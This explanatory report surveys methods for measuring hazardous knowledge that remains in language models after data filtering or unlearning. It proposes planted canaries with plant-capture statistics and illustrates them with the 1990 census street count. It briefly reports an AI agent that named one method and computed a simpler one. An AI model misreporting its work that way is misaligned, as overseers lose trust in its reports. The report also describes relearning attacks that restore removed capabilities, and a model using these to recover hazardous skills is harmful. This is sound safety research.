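# Planted canaries as a statistical tool for estimating residual hazardous knowledge in language models

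## What is a planted canary, and what would it be used to estimate?

A planted canary is a marked item that someone puts into a language model's training data so that a later test can check the model for it. Privacy researchers have used canaries since at least 2019 to test whether models reveal private records. A newer proposal would use them to estimate how much dangerous knowledge a model still holds after its developer has tried to exclude or remove it. The reasoning comes from wildlife counts, in which biologists estimate how many animals they have not seen from how often marked ones turn up.

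*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where such an estimate would help. The team, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained language models on about 410 million web documents and wanted the models to stay ignorant of biology that bears on biological weapons. They worked with a harmless proxy for that knowledge, which let them publish their methods in detail. From this main collection, they removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which was 8.42% of the total. The other 375 million or so documents passed with no further review.

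To estimate how many of those 375 million were on the subject after all, the team ran the list over 10,809 documents already labelled as on the subject, and it caught 98% of them. But nearly all of these were scientific papers, or versions of papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. Only 1,027 were ordinary web pages, and the team had drawn those from pages the list had already flagged, so the test could not include a web page that the list missed. The published figures are consistent with this. The catch rate was 98.02% without the web pages and 98.21% with them, which is the rise expected if all 1,027 counted as hits. The 98% is therefore good evidence of how well the list catches scientific papers, but only weak evidence for the rest of the web.

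Nobody has a list, or even a count, of the documents the filter missed. Estimating the count by reading a random sample of what passed works badly when the missed documents are rare. If one in 100,000 were on the subject, about 3,750 would have gone into training, and a reader would have to read about 100,000 documents, on average, to find the first.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has the same gap. The researchers used a classifier to score web documents for harmfulness, then audited its scores. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, 61% were benign. But they sampled only documents above the classifier's threshold, and they acknowledge that the audit "does not measure false negatives" below it. Missed harmful documents may be a bigger problem than false alarms. In a blog post on the biology experiment, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the team reported that removing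 so much data did little harm to the models' other abilities, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much.

### Keeping knowledge out, and taking it out

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model and often needs the most computing power and data, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The developer repeatedly adjusts the model to predict what comes next in a vast collection of text. Most of the model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or cooking comes from this stage.

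Filtering means removing documents or passages on a chosen subject before training a model. The choice between documents and passages matters. The experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggest that models can learn a capability from short stretches of text inside documents that are otherwise harmless. A filter that works on whole documents then has to discard a lot of good text to get at those stretches, or else let them through. (The subject there was medicine, as a stand-in, because the team could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.)

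Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen material. Writers use the word loosely, and *Position* (2026), a paper about that loose usage, distinguishes unlearning from making a model refuse certain questions and from overwriting one answer with another. A model that refuses to answer may still have all the knowledge it had before.

Most unlearning methods need a forget set, the training examples that the method is asked to remove. Experiments usually supply one, but a developer with a real model would have to assemble it, which is hard even for a pop song. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched one training collection for the words of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching stretches in at least 147 different documents. Across the web, the lyrics also appear in places such as a Python file and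 a restaurant review. Since the lyrics of one famous song are this scattered, a developer probably could not list every document that supports some piece of technical knowledge.

Residual hazardous knowledge is the dangerous knowledge a model still holds after its developer has filtered the training data or applied unlearning. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the narrower term "residual knowledge" for information that remains identifiable in a model's internal representations after unlearning, and proposes it as a warning sign that the unlearning fell short.

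### Four things called canaries

The word "canary" comes from the birds that miners carried to detect gas, and people who work on language models use it for at least four things.

Random secrets are the oldest kind of canary in this field. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced the method in 2019, and *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) gives a typical example. Its training data includes 20 copies of each of ten lines, and each line reads "My ID is:" followed by a random six-digit number. Since the number is random, the model has nowhere else to learn it. If the trained model assigns the right number a much higher probability than the alternatives, which researchers express as a score called exposure, the planted lines are almost certainly the reason. The drawback is that a random secret looks like nothing else in the data. *MADLAD-400* (2023), which introduces a large multilingual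 dataset, describes its 80,400 deliberately generic canaries as sharing minimal resemblance to natural text.

Invented facts are closer to knowledge in the ordinary sense. A statement about a person or place that does not exist has content, so a tester can ask about it in several wordings and see whether the model learned more than a string of characters. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tried a variant, using statements that contradict common knowledge, such as the claim that the sun rises in the west. It put them into prompts to see what leaks out of a conversation, so they are canaries in the wider sense but not planted canaries, which go into training data.

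A backdoor trigger is a pattern that a model has been trained to answer with a set response. A tester checks for it by supplying the pattern and seeing whether the response appears. If the trigger still works after filtering or unlearning, a learned behavior has survived, but how much we can infer from this about whether facts survive is an open question.

Planted canaries are different from canary strings, which are fixed codes printed in documents to ask developers to leave those documents out of training. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of test tasks for language models, whose creators wanted to keep the questions and answers out of future training data. A canary string labels a document and isn't used to estimate what share of some larger body of material got through.

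### From the planted share to the real one

Suppose a developer mixes 100 marked documents into the collection, runs the filter, and finds that five remain. If real documents on the subject get past the filter at the same rate, about 5% of them remain too. To test unlearning in the same way, the developer trains the model on a known number of invented facts, applies the unlearning method, and measures what share of those facts the model can still produce.

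Statisticians call this method plant-capture. It is a one-sample variant of capture-recapture, a family of methods that estimate a population's size from the overlap between two samples of it. In plant-capture, researchers add a known number of decoys to the population before the count.

To convert a surviving share of 5% into a number of documents, the developer also has to know how many real documents on the subject the filter caught. Counting everything the filter removed would overstate that number, because some of the removed documents are about other things. In the test by O'Brien and colleagues, only 44% to 58% of the documents that the term list flagged were on the subject, depending on which documents went into the test.

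The larger difficulty is that the inference holds only as far as the planted items are representative, meaning that the filter catches them, the model learns them and unlearning erases them at the same rates as the material they stand for. Researchers who work with canaries are wary of this step even in privacy testing, where the method is well established. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) write in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, that the inference from canaries to other training records "remains uncertain".

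In one of their experiments, they fine-tuned a small model (trained an existing model further on a narrower task) to rewrite emails, and attached four-digit codes to some of the emails as canaries. When some codes appeared twice in training and others up to 64 times, the codes that appeared twice left a clear trace in the model. When every code appeared only twice, that trace vanished, so it depended on how often the other codes were repeated. A developer who plants canaries would therefore have to consider how the canaries affect one another, as well as how closely they resemble the hazardous knowledge they stand in for.

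### Caught by a filter, or caught by a question

The wildlife analogy is ambiguous. An animal is caught when it is in the net, but with language models, two different things can do the catching, and their catches have opposite implications.

| | Counting documents | Counting facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the catching | A filter, run over the training data | A question, put to the trained model |
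| A caught item is | Gone from the data | Still in the model |
| The unknown remainder | Documents that the filter passed | Facts that no question has yet drawn out |

A study has to say whether it counts the documents a filter missed or the facts the model knows, because neither count can be inferred from the other. A filter could catch every document devoted to a subject while the model pieces the same facts together from passing mentions elsewhere. A document could also slip through and teach the model nothing that a test can find, as with the codes that appeared only twice. Studies of unlearning can count only facts, since the training is already over.

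Document counts look fairly tractable by comparison. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a set of test environments for AI agents, includes a task of this kind. The agent has to estimate how many distinct high-value documents a group of sources holds, while reading only small samples, and the instructions direct it to use capture-recapture on the overlap between sources. (In the run that the paper examines, the agent named the method and then computed something simpler.)

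Knowledge of facts is harder to test for, because a model that doesn't answer one question may still answer a differently worded one. In the experiments in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), researchers trained models on a set of facts and then applied unlearning. Many of the models passed as adequately unlearned when tested on the wordings used in unlearning. But when tested on paraphrases that hadn't been used, the same models still favoured the facts much more than a model that had never learned them.

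A model can know much more than it outputs, even without any unlearning. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to name mathematical theorems and human diseases, checked the answers against reference works, and counted the names that came up only once or twice. Many rare answers suggest that the model knows many more it has not yet given, and ecologists use the same logic to estimate unseen species. One version of ChatGPT named 702 theorems, and the method estimated that it knew 1,189 in total. The team reports that models typically expressed only 20% to 50% of what they were estimated to know. The method estimates the kind of hidden knowledge that matters for hazardous material, but it uses no planted items, so there is no known quantity inside the model to check the estimate against.

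### How far anyone has carried the idea

As of early December 2026, searches of arXiv and the open web found no study that plants items in training data, applies capture-recapture to what survives, and estimates the hazardous knowledge left in a language model, though each of these parts exists separately.

Several groups have come close to this idea. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) set out to estimate how much training text a model has memorized in total. They considered mark-and-recapture, the biologists' method, but rejected it because it assumes that every fish in the lake is equally easy to catch, whereas a model produces some memorized passages far more readily than others. The easy passages turn up in both samples, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate much too low. They used the Good–Turing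 method instead, which belongs to the same family as the theorem count. They planted no items either, and their target was memorized text of any kind.

Other uses of population estimators are less closely related. *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) uses them to score the quality of generated text. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses capture-recapture to estimate how many actions an AI agent's logs missed, and cites attempts to estimate how complete a security audit is and how many labels in a dataset are wrong. None of these is described as involving decoys or a model's knowledge.

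The closest match is probably *SynthSentry* (2026), which combines planted facts, data removal and a test of the resulting model. The researchers put eight facts about fictional entities into a small pool of text, added unwanted machine-made or repetitive material until it made up 70% of the whole, and divided the result into 37 pieces. They then discarded the pieces that looked worst, fine-tuned a small model on the rest and asked it for the eight facts. Recall stayed at or near its maximum until they had discarded more than 60% of the pieces. But the planted facts stood for content worth keeping, so the test measured how much good material the cleaning destroyed. The researchers did not use the result to estimate the size of anything unseen, and eight facts would be too few to do so.

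A developer may have tried the full procedure privately. When EleutherAI published its filtering results, it noted that some companies report filtering their training data for safety, but none describe their methods or how much data they remove.

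## How is the knowledge left after filtering measured now?

Most published filtering experiments compare a model trained on a whole collection of text with one trained only on what the filter let through. The difference in how well they perform on the filtered subject measures the filter's effect. To measure the knowledge that remains, researchers also need to know how a model with no knowledge of the subject would perform, which is harder to determine.

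The comparison also requires a second model, trained the same way but on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues could afford one because their models were small by current standards, and all their pretraining fitted within a $476,000 computing contract. The developer of a much larger model would have to pay for pretraining twice.

### Scores on a set of questions

The usual test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions. Subject experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but harmless in itself. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%.

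O'Brien and colleagues gave the test to models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that they had trained on 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). The unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the most strictly filtered one scored 39.9%. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the filtered model kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

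But much of that lead came from test-taking tricks. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. When the team showed three other models only the answer options, without the questions, all three picked the right answer to 405 questions. The filtered model scored 49.1% on those 405 questions and 34.7% on the other 868.

The team then tested the models on 1,076 suitable questions without showing the options side by side. They computed the probability each model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. In this format the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered one 24.4%, which is no better than guessing. By this measure the filtered model seems to have kept none of what the unfiltered model learned, whereas the side-by-side format suggested it had kept half.

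The second format is probably fairer, but the unfiltered model scores only 11 points above guessing on it, so a small amount of remaining knowledge would be hard to detect. The team also tried four combinations of a stricter and a looser filter. In the final phase of training, the looser filter removed about half as many documents as the stricter one, yet all four filtered models scored within three points of each other, both in this format and on the 868 harder questions. With around a thousand questions, chance alone can move a score by a point or two.

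Scores can also rise without any gain in knowledge. The team had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false content, then trained filtered models on the false versions, hoping to make their ignorance more durable. This training often raised the scores. False statements should not teach true answers, so the researchers suspect that the models learned enough of the field's language to exploit shortcuts in the test.

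The filter and the test also share a source. The team extracted its list of blocked terms from a set of papers that includes the ones the test's questions are based on. A fact from elsewhere in the field would be less likely to trigger the filter and less likely to appear in the test, so the scores probably overstate how well the filter works.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used a classifier instead of a word list. The classifier scored every document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. They trained filtered and unfiltered models on equal numbers of documents. Accuracy on WMDP was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it, which they describe as a 33% reduction relative to guessing. The filtered model therefore kept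 two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. That lead was under nine percentage points, so the test could measure only a small part of whatever the models knew.

In a recent real-world case, filtering left much more hazardous knowledge behind. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights, the parameters that let anyone run and modify the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

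The score alone doesn't show why so much survived. The filter may have missed some cyberattack material, or the test may mostly measure general programming skill, which such a filter wouldn't remove. The removal may also have come too late. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers from the model's size that it has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in post-training, the later stages that build skills and shape behavior. If so, the new model still has whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking in pretraining, and we can learn little about pretraining filters from this case.

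A closed-book test also doesn't measure what a model can do with information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models did well.

### Loss on text about the subject

Small models do too badly on tests like WMDP for the scores to mean much, so researchers who train them usually rely on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token given the ones before it, averaged over the text. A model that knows little medicine should have a high loss on medical papers.

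*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, some on unfiltered web pages, some without the documents that a classifier had marked as medical, and some with only the medical tokens hidden. The researchers measured each model's loss on medical papers, then calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. Matching the largest filtered models would take about one-thirtieth of the computing power used to train them after document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth after token filtering.

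The 7,000 is a ratio of computing power. Loss falls slowly as computing power grows, so a moderate difference in loss becomes a very large ratio. It doesn't mean that one seven-thousandth of the medical knowledge is left.

In the same study, models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so these tests barely showed a difference between the methods that was more than two hundredfold when estimated from loss. The difference was clearer in free-text answers to health questions. According to an AI judge, token filtering reduced the correctness of these answers at least tenfold, while document filtering reduced it less.

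Loss is an average, so a few very bad predictions can raise it as much as widespread ignorance does. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had particular reason to worry about this in *Beyond Data Filtering*, because their method, selective gradient masking, deletes part of the model. They reserve a small set of parameters for the unwanted subject, let documents labelled as being on that subject update only those parameters, and set the reserved parameters to zero after training.

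They tried this with biology on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The masked model had a higher loss on biology than either of them.

To check whether the loss had risen only because the deletion made a few biological terms extremely improbable, the team corrected for shifts in how readily the model produced each token, then examined the loss token by token. The increase was spread widely across the biology text, which is good evidence that the model had lost more than a few words.

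### How quickly the knowledge comes back

A little further training should restore knowledge that a model has suppressed, while knowledge it never had must be learned from scratch. Several teams therefore fine-tune the filtered model on the subject that was filtered out and measure how much text it needs to match an otherwise identical unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the WMDP collection of 24,453 biology papers. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this fine-tuning, over ten times as much as models with the best earlier safeguards added after pretraining. The team notes that such attacks give only a lower bound on what an attacker could make a model do, since a better attack might succeed sooner.

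Shilov and colleagues measured how many training steps each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on biology. The model trained without biology articles needed 325 steps, and the more strictly filtered one needed 350. A model that had undergone RMU, a common unlearning method, needed only 50. The masked model also needed 350, so its higher initial loss did not make it more resistant to relearning than the strictly filtered model.

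Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They treated medicine as the unwanted subject and removed the documents most related to it, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. After filtering alone, their largest model, with about a billion parameters, had to be trained on 0.10 million tokens from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. With suppression added, it had to be trained on 2.09 million.

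| Study | Size of the filtered model | Measure of recovery | Fine-tuning text on the subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | WMDP-Bio scores | Still resistant after 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Loss on Wikipedia's biology articles | 85 million tokens (weak filter), 92 million (strict) |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters | Loss on PubMed papers | 0.10 million tokens |

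These figures for filtering alone differ by a factor of several hundred or more, which is more than differences in how well the filters worked could explain. The way recovery was measured is probably part of the reason. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on educational web pages, then fine-tuned and tested on PubMed, so a model could catch up partly by learning how biomedical papers are written. Their results suggest this happened, since the suppressed model matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text early in fine-tuning but at the end still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone.

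Relearning speed is still a useful check on the other measures. When Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to their largest filtered model, it did worse on medical questions than the suppressed model, which suggested that it retained less medical knowledge. But it then relearned from 0.15 million tokens, about a fourteenth of what the suppressed model needed.

In another test, on a small model, ordinary training and suppression shared the running record of past updates that is used to compute each new one. This raised the loss on medical papers to 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 above it when the records were separate. But undoing the suppression took almost the same amount of fine-tuning in both versions.

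Slow relearning doesn't establish that a model started with less knowledge. Suppression may remove the facts the filter missed, or it may leave them in place and make new ones harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi leave that question to future work.

### What the filter missed

Developers can also measure the filter itself by running it over labeled documents and computing its recall, the share of documents on the subject that it catches. Recall depends heavily on which documents they use. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, measured their 98% recall mostly on scientific papers.

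Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they used a language model's answers to WMDP questions as the harmful documents and its answers to ordinary science questions as the harmless ones. A large model given written instructions classified these best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful.) A much smaller classifier, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94.

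The two classifiers ranked the other way round in real filtering. The small classifier on its own produced the reduction on WMDP described above. When the team added the large model as a second step, the trained model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. If this difference can reverse the ranking of two classifiers, recall measured on synthetic documents is a poor guide to how much harmful text the filter missed.

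A classifier can also distort the test of the trained model. Glarou and Jaggi used the same classifier to choose which documents to remove and to sort some of the test documents into medical and general. If it fails to recognise some kind of medical document, documents of that kind stay in the training data and count as general text in the test. The researchers acknowledge this risk, and they used PubMed papers and exam questions as outside checks.

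They also argue that better selection would not fully solve the problem. A filter relies on an estimate, made before training, of which documents teach the subject. That estimate may not match what the model learns from the remaining text, so learning can persist "even under sophisticated data selection".

In the token-level study, the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When the researchers flipped more labels at random, the first few extra errors made filtering much less effective, and later ones mattered less. Real errors are unlikely to be random, because filters tend to miss documents that have something in common, such as unusual vocabulary.

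Shilov and colleagues controlled how much unwanted text got past the filter. They trained models on simple stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left a chosen share of the Spanish text unlabelled. With ordinary filtering, the models' loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a little Spanish text got through.

Researchers measured how much Spanish their masking method let through by first training a series of ordinary models on all the English text plus known amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve linking the amount of Spanish in the training data to the loss on Spanish, which they used to convert a masked model's loss into an equivalent amount of Spanish. One masked model had 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens in its training data, but its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained with 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many.

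Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to estimating the amount of material from a measurement of the model. But the method relied on the researchers knowing how much Spanish they had put in, and they had to train a new model for each point on the curve. A developer who filters web text doesn't know how much hazardous material the text originally contained.

The models were also tiny. The token-level study found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but warned that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses.

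### Knowledge a model has not shown

All of these measures depend on questions or texts that people chose. KnowSum, the method behind the theorem count by Li and colleagues, avoids this by having the model produce the items. It also doesn't require a matching model trained on unfiltered data.

For theorems, the team sent each model the same request 30,000 times, asking for 20 theorems each time. They merged different names for the same theorem, counted how often each theorem appeared, and extrapolated from those counts.

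The extrapolation is a version of the Good–Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used the same reasoning in 1976 to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew. The method infers unseen answers from rare ones, and it assumes that each theorem the model knows appears at its own constant rate.

Write n₁ for the number of theorems that appeared exactly once, n₂ for those that appeared twice, and so on. If the team repeated the whole exercise once, the expected number of new theorems would be

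n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ + …

For t further rounds, the formula becomes

t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

The signs alternate because the formula is a series expansion of the chance that a theorem is absent from the first round but appears in a later one.

Li and colleagues set t to 100. The first three weights would be 100, −10,000 and 1,000,000, so small chance variations in the counts would swamp the result. They therefore use a smoothed version, which stops after k terms and shrinks each weight by multiplying it by a probability. With k = 8, which worked best for most of the models, the first two weights are about 7.7 and −26.

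Including an estimate of the unseen theorems can change which model appears to have more knowledge. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and the newer GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o.

To test the method, the team hid part of the data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the part they used. The published totals come from extrapolating a hundredfold.

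Some of those totals can't be right. The team estimated that one model, Mistral-7B, knew 1,723 anatomical diseases (those that affect a particular part of the body) but only 1,276 human diseases of all kinds, a category that includes the anatomical ones. Extrapolating that far is evidently unreliable, at least for some models.

The estimate also depends on how the researchers question the model. Clearer instructions, longer lists and more random sampling all raised it. "Total knowledge" here means what the model would produce if the same request continued for a hundred times as long.

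The method would be harder still to use on hazardous knowledge, because it requires a reference list to check answers against and knowledge that comes in separate, countable items. As Li and colleagues point out, knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it, and the same presumably goes for the name of a technique. The assumption of a steady rate also fits poorly with models trained to refuse dangerous requests. A fact that a model has learned but never outputs has a rate of zero, so the estimate would miss it however many times the model was asked.

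## How can decoys estimate a population that nobody can count?

Plant-capture, which uses decoys and a single count, is a shortcut through an older method that uses two counts and no decoys.

Suppose a biologist nets 40 fish from a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later the biologist nets 50 fish and finds marks on ten of them, or one-fifth. If the marked fish have mixed with the others, they should also make up about one-fifth of all the fish in the lake. Forty is one-fifth of 200, so the lake holds about 200 fish.

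Write N₁ for the size of the first sample, N₂ for the size of the second, and m for the number of members that appear in both. The estimated population is

N₁·N₂/m

Statisticians call this the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, partly after C. G. Johannes Petersen, who used marking to study plaice in 1896. It requires a closed population, meaning no members join or leave between the two samples. It also requires marked and unmarked members to be equally easy to catch.

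The second netting caught ten of the 40 marked fish, or 25%, so its 50 fish are probably about 25% of the fish in the lake, which again gives 200. In this calculation, the first netting only serves to put a known number of marked fish in the water. A biologist who could bring marked fish from somewhere else would need to net only once.

### One count and a known number of decoys

Laska and Meisner (1993), in *A plant-capture method for estimating the size of a population*, worked out the statistics of plant-capture and applied the method to homeless people, who are hard to count twice because some of the people on a street one night are gone the next and researchers can't mark them. Similar ideas had appeared earlier in estimates of illegal big-game kills from simulated violations and of software faults from errors that programmers inserted on purpose.

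Researchers add R decoys, or "plants", to a population of unknown size H. The count catches n_R of the decoys and n_H of the real members. The share of decoys caught is an estimate of p, the capture probability:

p = n_R/R

If the count caught real members at the same rate, n_H is about p times H, which gives

H = n_H/p = R·n_H/n_R

Martin, Laska and colleagues (1997), in *Issues in the Use of a Plant-Capture Method*, derive this by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values of p and H that make the observed counts most probable. For a given H, the best p is the share of everyone present who was caught, (n_H + n_R)/(H + R). For a given p, the best H is n_H/p. Both conditions hold only when p equals n_R/R. The estimated capture probability therefore depends only on the decoys, so anything unusual about them directly affects the population estimate.

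Gormley and Goudie (2013) show in *Estimation for the Schnabel census with plants* that the R decoys play the same mathematical role as a first sample of R members from a population of H + R. They also find that decoys help most when the counts are small or moderate. If biologists draw three samples of five animals from a population of 100, there is a 45% chance that no animal turns up twice, in which case the maximum likelihood estimate doesn't exist. Adding 20 decoys cuts the chance of this failure to about 1%.

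The plant-capture formula can fail too. A count might catch no decoys at all, and the formula then divides by zero. With ten decoys and a capture probability of one-half, this happens about once in a thousand counts. An expectation is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and one infinite outcome makes the average infinite however rare it is. The estimate therefore has no finite expectation. Laska and Meisner proposed a replacement:

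(R + 1)·n_H/(n_R + 1)

Adding one to the number of decoys caught keeps the denominator above zero, and adding one to R almost exactly offsets the effect. The average of the new estimate is

H·(1 − (1 − p)^(R + 1))

This falls short of H by a fraction equal to the probability that R + 1 decoys would all go uncaptured. If the capture probability is 5%, the shortfall is about 0.6% with 100 decoys and 57% with only ten.

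An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one count. Wang, Lysy and Béliveau (2024), in *Plant-Capture Methods for Estimating Population Size from Uncertain Plant Captures*, simulated counts with a capture probability of 70%. The typical error was about 8% with 100 decoys among 1,500 people, and 24% with 15 decoys among 150. (In these simulations, about a fifth of the decoys could not tell whether the count had included them, which made the estimates somewhat less precise.)

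A developer who filters training data cares less about H than about the part the filter missed, which is H − n_H. In the earlier example, five of 100 planted documents got past the filter. If the filter also removed 9,500 real documents on the subject, the first formula gives 100 × 9,500/95, or 10,000 documents in all, so about 500 remain. If chance had let through three or seven planted documents instead, the estimated total would hardly change, at 9,794 or 10,215, but the estimated number remaining would be 294 or 715. The second estimate varies so much because, when a filter catches nearly everything, the estimate of what it missed depends on a handful of decoys.

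### The street count of March 1990

Plant-capture gained attention from its use in the 1990 US census. On the night of March 20–21, the Census Bureau made its first systematic attempt to include people living on the street. From 2 to 4 a.m., census takers went to parks, bus and train stations, areas under bridges and other places where homeless people were thought to stay. Local governments, police, groups working with homeless people and the Bureau's district offices had listed these sites.

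The enumerators had instructions to interview everyone visible and awake, except people in uniform or obviously earning money, and to count sleepers without waking them. They did not ask whether anyone was homeless, so H was strictly the number of people at the sites who were eligible for the count.

The Bureau wanted to know how well its enumerators followed these procedures, and researchers at the Nathan Kline Institute, the psychiatric research center where Laska and Meisner worked, wanted to test their estimator. Local research teams placed observers at a random sample of the listed sites, with 60 each in Chicago, Los Angeles, New Orleans and Phoenix and 127 in New York. *Assessment of S-Night Street Enumeration in the 1990 Census* (Martin, 1992), the Bureau's working paper on the exercise, gives 120 for New York.

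The observers were to arrive at 1:45 a.m. and leave at 4:15. They had to stay in the open within the site's boundaries, dress and behave to blend in, and neither approach nor avoid the enumerators. The observers reported that the enumerators stayed at each site for only about 15 minutes on average.

Nobody followed the enumerators to see whom they counted, so the observers had to judge for themselves whether they had been counted. Right after the count, they filled in a questionnaire that asked whether an enumerator had interviewed them and, if not, whether they thought one had counted them anyway ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). A "yes" to either question meant a capture. Each observer also filled in a census form the way they believed the enumerator had, so that district staff could find the matching real form and remove it from the count.

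In New Orleans, the enumerators counted 109 people at 18 sites. Of the 58 decoys there, 45 said an enumerator had interviewed or counted them. The first formula gives 58 × 109/45 and its replacement gives 59 × 109/46, both about 140 people. The enumerators therefore probably missed about 31 people, or 22%. If the "maybes" also count as captures, the estimate falls to 126.

Wang and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and estimated about 70 for New Orleans, rather than 140. They assumed that the 109 still included the decoys whom enumerators had caught. But according to Martin, district staff removed the decoys' forms, so 140 fits the published procedure better. Staff probably had trouble matching the forms of decoys who were counted without an interview. But only about six decoys in New Orleans said they had definitely been counted that way, so any resulting error should be small.

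Martin and colleagues made the same calculation for each city, with and without the "maybes":

| City | Decoys | People counted | Estimated capture probability | Projected population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago | 13 | 11 | 0.21–0.57 | 19–51 |
| New Orleans | 58 | 109 | 0.78–0.86 | 126–140 |
| Phoenix | 26 | 104 | 0.78–0.81 | 128–134 |
| New York | 94 | 1,240 | 0.60–0.74 | 1,683–2,067 |
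| Los Angeles | 25 | 217 | 0.65–0.77 | 282–332 |
| Total | 216 | 1,681 | 0.65–0.77 | 2,238–2,724 |

Overall, the enumerators counted 1,681 people, or 62% to 75% of the 2,238 to 2,724 that the method projected. New York contributes the most to these totals, and more than half of its count, 653 people, came from a single transport terminal. The Chicago estimate is nearly useless because only two of the 13 decoys there were sure they had been counted and another five answered "maybe". The projection is either 51 or 19, depending on how those five are treated.

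The table covers only the 83 sites where observers saw enumerators. Observers at another 45 sites saw none. The Bureau's records show people counted at 16 of these sites, so enumerators had probably come without the observers noticing, or had gone to a slightly different place. The other 29 sites had a count of zero, and enumerators may never have visited them.

Martin and colleagues left out all 45 sites, which they acknowledge tends to make the capture probability too high. The effect could be large. In Los Angeles, the capture probability was 0.77 with the "maybes" included, but only 39% of decoys were certainly or probably counted in Martin's figures, which also cover the decoys who saw no enumerators at sites with a count of zero.

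The researchers also compared the projections with the observers' own estimates of the number of people present. The observers' estimates ranged from 118 to 242 in New Orleans and from 110 to 140 in Phoenix, and both projections fell within those ranges. In Los Angeles, the projections exceeded the observers' high estimate of 250. In New York, they were about twice the high estimate of 900 or more, partly because each observer in the terminal had watched only part of it.

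This is a fairly weak check because people came and went during the two hours that the observers' estimates covered. Martin also found only low correlations across sites between these estimates and the census counts.

### What the method assumes

Martin and colleagues assume that the decoys' reports are accurate, that the enumerators carry out the count as planned and in plain view, and that the decoys are well mixed into the population, so that their experience of the count represents everyone else's.

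Inaccurate reports were most likely at large sites with several levels or passageways, where an observer in one part might not see enumerators counting in another. An observer who wrongly reports a miss lowers the estimated capture probability and so inflates the population estimate. False reports of a capture have the opposite effect, but the researchers thought observers were more likely to overlook enumerators than to imagine them.

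Observers at ten sites reported that enumerators came early. Enumerators who came before the decoys arrived could count the real occupants but not the decoys, which again makes the population look too large. About 19% of observers also said that enumerators approached only people who looked homeless, despite training that stressed counting everyone. Martin suggests that publicity about a "count of the homeless" led some enumerators to ignore the procedure.

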